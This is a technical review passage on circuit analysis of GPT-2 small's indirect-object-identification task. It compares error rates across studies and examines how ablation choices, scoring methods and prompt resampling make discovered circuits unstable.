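Several differences between the prompts could explain why the S-inhibition heads don't treat the two cases alike. In "Mary had a good day", Mary is a person and the subject of the sentence, just as John is in the sentence about the gift. In "Mary Park", the name belongs to a place and comes just before a noun. If the S-inhibition heads respond to people or to the subjects of clauses, they would attend more to the first kind of repetition. The distance between the first "Mary" and the second also differs. The forum experiment changed only the park's name, so its results can't distinguish between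 these explanations.

The experiment also measured attention without patching any heads, so it shows where each head reads but not how much that information changes the answer. Replacing the duplicate token heads' output at the park's name would show whether their signal causes the small drop. Patching the S-inhibition heads would show whether the shifts in their attention affect the answer.

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, shifted their attention towards the park's name much more than the ordinary name movers did, and this remains unexplained. McDougall and colleagues found that both heads perform copy suppression, so they can attend to any "Mary" in the text, including the one in "Mary Park". The ordinary name movers receive a signal about the positions of the opening names, so the park's name may match their queries less well. If this is right, some of the drop of 0.23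 could come from stronger copy suppression and be unrelated to S-inhibition.

Testing that idea would require removing the effects of both negative heads. McDougall and colleagues found that when they ablate head 10.7, head 11.10 often compensates by suppressing the predictions that 10.7 would have suppressed. Removing only one head could therefore make copy suppression look less important than it is.

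### Detecting a repetition before acting on it

Training experiments with other models also show that detection and suppression are separate. *Detection Without Suppression* followed 15 training runs from two model families and found that IOI accuracy drops below chance before it recovers. During this dip, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 41% of the time, although a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations at S2) was 99% accurate at identifying whether the name was a repeat.

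The probe result is weaker evidence than the patching results, because a probe already reaches about 89% at S2 in a model with random weights. During the dip, replacing S2 with a non-repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.94. After the recovery, the same replacement lowered it by 4.13. Repeating "John" therefore makes the model more likely to answer "John" during the dip and much less likely to after the recovery.

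Learning the first of these effects helps a language model predict text, since a name that has occurred twice often occurs again. GPT-2 small may retain some of this tendency. A second "Mary" could then raise the name's score by making it more prominent and also lower it through S-inhibition, with the net change depending on which effect was stronger. That could explain why the forum experiment found a small average drop with large differences between pairs. This is speculation for GPT-2 small, since the evidence comes from other models during training.

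### Why the studies report different error rates

Estimates of how often GPT-2 small fails when both names repeat range from about 5% to 32%:

| Study | What repeats the indirect object's name | First name in the example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum experiment | "Mary Park" | John | 5.5% |
| 2024 study | "Mary was happy" | Mary | About 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | "Mary had a good day" and four similar sentences | John | 23.4% |
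| Rai and colleagues | "Mary was talking on the phone" | Mary | 31.6% |

Name order is unlikely to be the main reason the error rates differ. The model should do better when "Mary" comes first, but Rai and colleagues' example has this order and their prompts have the highest error rate. Chance is also a poor explanation for that rate, because it is eight percentage points above Wang and colleagues' and the margin of error with 500 prompts is about four points.

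Accuracy also depends on the scoring method. It is lower when the model has to produce the right name as its next word than when only the two names are compared, which partly explains why Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured only 79.7% on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues and the forum experiment compared only the two names. Rai and colleagues probably did too, because their accuracy on ordinary prompts is about 99%, while the stricter scoring gave about 91% in another study. The scoring method therefore probably doesn't explain why Rai and colleagues found more errors than Wang and colleagues.

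The 11% is harder to interpret because the 2024 study reported that the model returned the right answer with about 89% confidence, which could mean a probability or the share of prompts that the model gets right. The mean logit difference of 2.118 on DoubleIO prompts fits both readings. A difference of 2.118 gives "Mary" 89% of the two names' combined probability. With that mean, the model would also make errors on about 11% of prompts if the logit differences were normally distributed and varied as much as Wang and colleagues' result implies for their adversarial prompts. If the 89% is a probability, the true error rate could be higher or lower than 11%.

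The logit differences give a clearer comparison, and they also show a real difference between the prompts. The model scored 2.118 on DoubleIO prompts but only 1.23 on Wang and colleagues' version, even though the indirect object's name occurs twice in both. (It scored almost the same, 1.227, on TripleIO prompts, but that is a coincidence.)

Wording is the most likely cause. The inserted sentences differ in meaning, and a person who is talking on the phone may seem a less likely recipient for a drink than one who is happy. They also differ in length, since "Mary was happy" has three words, Wang and colleagues' five sentences average about five, and "Mary was talking on the phone" has six. The error rate rises with length across these three sets of prompts, but three sets are too few to establish a trend, especially since their templates and objects may also differ. Wang and colleagues' sentences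 range from three to six words and use the same templates, so scoring each sentence separately would be a simple test of whether length matters.

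## How much of the measured variation comes from the method?

Much of the variation in a circuit's edges comes from the method. Researchers can get very different IOI circuits from GPT-2 small on the same prompts by restarting the search or ablating differently. The difference between ABBA and BABA prompts is harder to attribute to the method, because it appears under methods with different weaknesses.

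A search may return one set of edges for ABBA prompts and another for BABA prompts. This may be because GPT-2 small computes the two answers differently, or because the search returns a different set every time it runs. To tell which, we need to know how much the returned circuits differ when the model's computation stays the same.

### Different circuits that give the same answers

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for IOI circuits with as little in common as possible. They used a search that gives each edge a trainable on/off switch. It looks for what they call a sheaf, a circuit that still does the task when every other edge carries zero. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

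loss = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness + λ₃ · overlap.

The fidelity term rewards right answers, the sparsity term penalises large sheaves, and the completeness term penalises a sheaf if the rest of the model can still do the task.

The two sheaves have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the real overlap is about twice that. Each sheaf alone scores the right name higher than the wrong one on every test prompt. When either sheaf is removed, the rest of the model is right about 46% of the time.

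They also repeated several searches with different random seeds or, for ACDC, with the heads in each layer in a different order. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but ACDC tests edges one at a time, so the order affects which edges it removes.

| Search on IOI | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Ratio | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sheaves, overlap penalised | 96 | 2,351 | 4.1% | 100% |
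| 20 sheaves, overlap penalised | 11 | 7,382 | 0.15% | 99.6% |
| 20 sheaves, different seeds only | 20 | 6,560 | 0.30% | 99.95% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the choice of name | 35 | 644 | 5.4% | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on all next words | 226 | 787 | 28.7% | 97.0% |
| ACDC, resample ablation | 174 | 608 | 28.6% | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 302 | 6,951 | 4.3% | 87.5% |

The ratio falls as more circuits are added, so it can only be compared between rows with the same number of runs. Even without the penalty, two sheaves from different seeds had an overlap of 18.5%. If this search had produced both an ABBA circuit and a BABA circuit, an overlap that low between them would therefore be weak evidence that word order changes the circuit.

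Each of the 20 sheaves contains about 3% of the model's edges, and 11 or 20 edges appear in all of them. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common, so the results do not show that the choice of edges is arbitrary.

Overlap also depends on whether one counts edges or nodes. The two sheaves that share 4.1% of their edges share 64.2% of their nodes. However, each sheaf uses around 70% of all the nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. When two circuits each include most of the model's nodes, having many heads in common is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

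### A circuit can be accurate without being what the model uses

Chen and colleagues show that many subgraphs of GPT-2 small can pick the right name in isolation. They conclude that the model has many competing mechanisms for IOI, all active when it runs normally. This conclusion is stronger than the result, because a subgraph could pick the right name through a mechanism that has little influence on the full model.

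For example, their smallest sheaf has only three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from the first MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. On its own, it is right on 86.7% of IOI prompts.

The sheaf's wiring suggests how it works. Head 10.7 receives nothing through its queries or keys, so it attends equally to every position in the prompt. It is also one of the negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" about twice as much. If this is right, the sheaf just counts names and doesn't need duplicate token heads, induction heads or S-inhibition, all of which affect the full model's answer when researchers patch them.

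Prompts that repeat both names would test this explanation. A sheaf that counts names should favour neither name on DoubleIO prompts and "John" on TripleIO prompts, whereas the full model still favours "Mary" on both.

Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the full model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. They take this as evidence that no single edge is necessary. The result is puzzling because the three edges form a chain, so removing one should stop whatever passes along all three.

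Accuracy is an easy standard for a circuit to meet because it ignores how strongly the model prefers the right name, and these tests used only prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly. The Edge Pruning results suggest that fewer circuits meet a stricter standard. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair had an overlap of 34%, compared with 6.4% when they only had to choose the right name. Chen and colleagues instead explain the higher overlap by arguing that the stricter objective keeps edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with IOI. Both explanations could be true. Testing whether the competing sheaves also reproduce the model's errors and its logit difference on each prompt would show how many of them remain plausible.

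When Chen and colleagues barred the three edges from the search, they found no sheaf with accuracy above 80% on mixed ABBA and BABA prompts, though they still found sparse sheaves that worked well for either order alone. A sheaf for one order can succeed by always choosing the name in the same position, without detecting any repetition. Two such sheaves would have different edges and fail on each other's prompts, regardless of how the full model handles the two orders.

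The transfer tests by Rai and colleagues are less exposed to this problem. Their normalised score subtracts the result on a corrupted prompt that has the same opening names in the same places, so a constant preference for the first name would raise both results equally and cancel out.

### Does the theory predict duplicate circuits?

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model should contain duplicate circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on a given prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. They then divide the possible outputs into small bins. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two must fall into the same bin and give almost the same output. With enough circuits per bin, two of them must also have few edges in common.

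The number of bins grows quickly, however. For *s* edges with effects no larger than *B*, and bins of width δ, the proof allows for up to

(⌈2*sB*/δ⌉ + 1)^*D* bins,

where *D* is the number of logits compared across all the prompts. Each additional logit at least doubles this number. The proof also counts only one removable edge for each head and MLP, which makes 156 in GPT-2 small and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. It can therefore guarantee a duplicate only when *D* is below 156. A test on a few hundred prompts already exceeds this.

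Dividing the model more finely, into 32,491 edges, allows far more circuits, so duplicates remain plausible. But the experiments are much better evidence for duplicates than the proof is.

### How much do circuits change when the prompts are resampled?

A search can also be unstable because it averages noisy scores over a limited number of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this in GPT-2 small in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They first ablated each edge separately on individual prompts, for IOI and a year-prediction task, and compared the exact effects with EAP's gradient-based estimates.

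An edge's exact effect, measured by direct ablation, typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. The gradient approximation can't have caused this variation, because direct ablation doesn't use it. The same edge matters more on some prompts than on others, although part of the variation may come from which corrupted prompt supplied the replacement value.

With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. If the approximation's errors are independent of the true effects, a rise in the standard deviation from half the mean to the whole mean implies that about three quarters of the relative variance comes from the approximation. Differences between two prompts' EAP scores would then be mostly noise.

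Méloux and colleagues next tested whole circuits found with EAP-IG, the method behind most of the transfer results. They changed the prompts in three ways and compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard similarity. These are the results for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Change between searches | Mean similarity | Standard deviation | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.67 | 0.13 | 11% |
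| New prompts from the same generator | 0.88 | 0.08 | 3% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.89 | 0.09 | 1% |

Two circuits of equal size share 80% of their edges when their similarity is 0.67, and 94% when it is 0.88. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a similarity of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples to be called stable. The IOI circuit does not meet this threshold.

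Resampling changed the circuit more than drawing new prompts did, which is odd because the two should produce roughly similar sampling noise when the datasets are the same size. The searches may have differed in the number of prompts or in another setting, so it isn't clear which figure better measures ordinary noise.

Paraphrasing had no more effect than drawing new prompts. This is evidence against the idea that any rewording changes which edges GPT-2 small uses, at least among the most important ones. It doesn't contradict Franco and colleagues' finding of small differences between templates, because their traces also recorded which channels each edge uses.

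Rai and colleagues' circuits vary more than this. Their overlap across word orders and voices is 0.57, well below 0.88 but almost equal to their baseline of 0.58 for separate halves of one form's prompts. They don't name the model used for that baseline. Only the overlap of 0.30 after switching from names to letter labels is clearly lower than ordinary noise would produce.

Circuits can be unstable even if the model doesn't contain several equally good ones, and Méloux and colleagues treat these as separate problems. If a circuit changes because the dataset is small or the scores are approximate, more prompts or exact ablation should stabilize it. If several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, even unlimited data would not narrow them to one. A few edges close to the cut-off can also make a circuit unstable while its important edges stay the same. Jaccard similarity can't reveal this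 because it counts every edge equally.

### Changing the settings

Researchers must also choose how to score edges, average the scores and replace ablated activations. Méloux and colleagues varied all of these at once in GPT-2 small on the task of predicting years. Across 330 circuits, 464 of the model's edges appeared at least once, 94 in at least 30% of the circuits, and only seven in more than 80%. This experiment did not use IOI, but it shows how few edges can be selected consistently when these settings change in the same model.

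The ACDC results show how the choice of ablation affects the circuit found for IOI. With the same threshold, zero ablation produced circuits of about 2,195 edges on average, and resample ablation produced circuits of about 353. The larger circuits were slightly less accurate. Zero ablation also removes the grammatical information that a name should come next, so the circuit needs extra edges to supply it. The two kinds of ablation test for different things, so their circuits should differ even if the model's computation stays the same.

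Faithfulness also depends on the ablation, as the published circuit showed when it scored much lower with resample ablation. A difference in faithfulness between two forms of prompt is evidence about the model only if the ablation was the same for both, including the number of reference prompts and how closely they resemble the form being tested.

Ablating nodes and ablating edges are also different tests. Wang and colleagues kept or removed whole heads at particular positions, so every connection between two heads in their circuit stays intact, whereas an edge circuit can include both heads but cut the connection between them. A list of heads could therefore be faithful on both ABBA and BABA prompts while an edge circuit with exactly those heads is faithful on only one, because it lacks a connection required for the other order.

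Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts in GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the word embeddings, and found that even the strength of the noise affected the results. Across amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, the similarity between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at about 0.2. Most IOI studies don't have to choose an amplitude because they corrupt prompts by changing a name, but they still have to decide which name to change and what to replace it with.

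The scoring method can reverse a conclusion about transfer. Rai and colleagues used EAP, EAP-IG and direct ablation to find circuits from ABBA and BABA prompts. The EAP circuit from ABBA prompts scored −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA, while the one from BABA prompts scored −0.25 on ABBA and 0.12 on BABA. The ABBA circuit therefore did better on BABA prompts than the BABA circuit did, the opposite of the result with the other two methods.

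This disagreement is not a good reason to doubt the other results, because neither EAP circuit explains even the prompts it came from. Rai and colleagues don't treat their weak EAP circuits as evidence about mechanisms. The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' finding that EAP circuits for IOI changed when only the names in the prompts did. They attribute the change to the method because they regard the names as irrelevant to the task. But names can affect the computation in GPT-2 small, and EAP is noisy, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

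### Merging token positions

Most automated searches give an edge one score for the whole prompt by adding up its effects at every token. Suppose an edge raises the logit difference by 0.5 at S2 and lowers it by 0.5 at END. Its total score is zero, so the search drops it. On another form of prompt, the same edge might act only at S2, so the search keeps it. The two circuits then differ by that edge even though its effect at S2 is identical.

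Merging positions can also make two different computations look the same. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 do one job at S2 and another at the IO position, but a circuit that doesn't distinguish positions would show the same heads in both cases.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* avoids these problems by scoring each position separately, but it splits IOI into an ABBA and a BABA dataset, so its analysis is divided by name order from the start. Pooling the two orders and comparing positions by number would not help, because an edge that does the same job in both orders would appear to have moved.

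Labelling positions by role would make the circuits comparable. An edge into S1+1 would then count as the same edge in both orders, whether the word there is "went" or "and". The same labels could align templates of different lengths.

Separate positions need care during ablation too, since S2 Hacking arose from keeping duplicate detection at one position and removing it at another.

Méloux and colleagues give a small example of how much the treatment of positions can change a circuit. They ran EAP-IG on IOI in the larger Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, once with one average activation for all positions and once with a separate average for each position. The first circuit had seven edges and the second had six, and they shared only two. However, both circuits' outputs differed from the model's on more than 70% of prompts, so neither is a useful account of how Llama does the task.

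### What the existing controls rule out

Rai and colleagues' noise floor helps support a claim about one particular circuit. When the ABBA circuit falls short on BABA prompts by much more than the noise floor, the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain the gap.

But they resampled only the test prompts and not the prompts used to find the circuit, so the noise floor doesn't include the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. An ABBA circuit found on different prompts or with a different seed might do better on BABA. This is less likely because the ABBA circuits found with EAP-IG and with direct ablation both failed, though both searches used the same kind of corrupted prompt and ignored token positions. Repeating the search on resampled prompts, then testing each new circuit on both orders, would give a noise floor for the claim that ABBA circuits in general fail to transfer.

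Random partitions test a different claim, that grouping similar prompts reveals separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by their edge scores and found a circuit for each group. They then split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each of those too. Since the random groups contain the same mixture of prompts, any difference between their circuits must come from sampling or the search.

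The random-group control supports the division between IOI and the task of continuing a repeated list. In GPT-2 small, the prompts for the two tasks fell into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Circuits from the IOI groups were mostly faithful only on IOI, and circuits from the list groups only on lists, whereas circuits from random groups worked on both tasks.

Within a task, the evidence is weaker. Across all their models, Rai and colleagues found seven pairs of forms in which neither form's circuit transferred to the other. The circuits from similar prompts separated the two forms clearly in four of these pairs and partly in a fifth, but random groups also showed a boundary in two of the seven. Where transfer succeeded in at least one direction, as it does for ABBA and BABA, the real groups were not consistently easier to tell apart than random ones.

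The groups still follow name order in GPT-2 small, which random groups would not do. The edge scores must therefore differ systematically between the two orders, but the difference may be too small to require two circuits.

We also can't infer the number of mechanisms from the number of groups. Rai and colleagues fixed the number of groups in advance because their automatic rule split the prompts too finely, producing a median of ten groups for sets that contained only two or three forms. But on a mixture of six forms of IOI in GPT-2 small, the same rule chose two or three groups, depending on the clustering method.

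Franco and colleagues traced each prompt separately, which rules out more of the possible causes of variation. Their method needs no corrupted prompt and does not average over a dataset, so neither resampling nor the choice of a third name can explain why the circuits divide by name order. It also uses no trained switches, which could end up with different settings for each seed.

Tracing still uses a threshold, so a small difference in strength can determine whether an edge appears. The threshold varies with the number of tokens, which could explain some of the apparent variation between templates of different lengths. At END, the threshold is the same for both name orders of a template, so it can't explain the division there. If several signals have the same effect, the trace may also include some and leave out others.

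The evidence that ABBA and BABA prompts carry different signals depends least on these choices. Wang and colleagues reversed the model's answer by swapping the output of four specified S-inhibition heads between the two orders. They did this in the full model, without having to rank edges or choose a cut-off. A different search could change the list of edges around those heads, but it would not change this result.

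### A comparison that would separate the two explanations

One could measure the method's share directly with matched prompts. Each pair would have the same template, names, place and object, and would differ only in name order. Each prompt would also have several corrupted versions with different third names. The experimenter would then:

1. Ablate every edge directly on every prompt, with positions labelled by role.
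2. Divide the variance in each edge's effect into the parts due to name order, template, the names and the third name.
3. Repeat the measurement on new prompts and check whether the same edges differ again.

Méloux and colleagues have already ablated every edge on individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, so the amount of computation is manageable. Variation due to the third name would come from the method, because the original prompt, and therefore the model's normal computation on it, stays the same. If name order consistently affected the same edges more than the third name did, the difference would come from the model.

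For whole circuits, a similar comparison would run the search many times within each order and calculate

excess difference = mean distance between orders − mean distance within an order.

Based roughly on Rai and colleagues' average similarities, the excess is 0.43 − 0.42 = 0.01 for changes of word order or voice and 0.70 − 0.42 = 0.28 for names and letter labels. A few important edges could easily have little effect on the first figure, so the excess should be measured in faithfulness as well as overlap.

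Even if the excess is reliable, one circuit could still explain both orders while the search keeps finding others, a possibility Chen and colleagues raise. Searching directly for such a circuit would test this. It would have to match the model's logit difference on each ABBA and BABA prompt, reproduce the model's errors, and remain faithful when both names are repeated. A three-edge shortcut that counts names would probably fail the last test.
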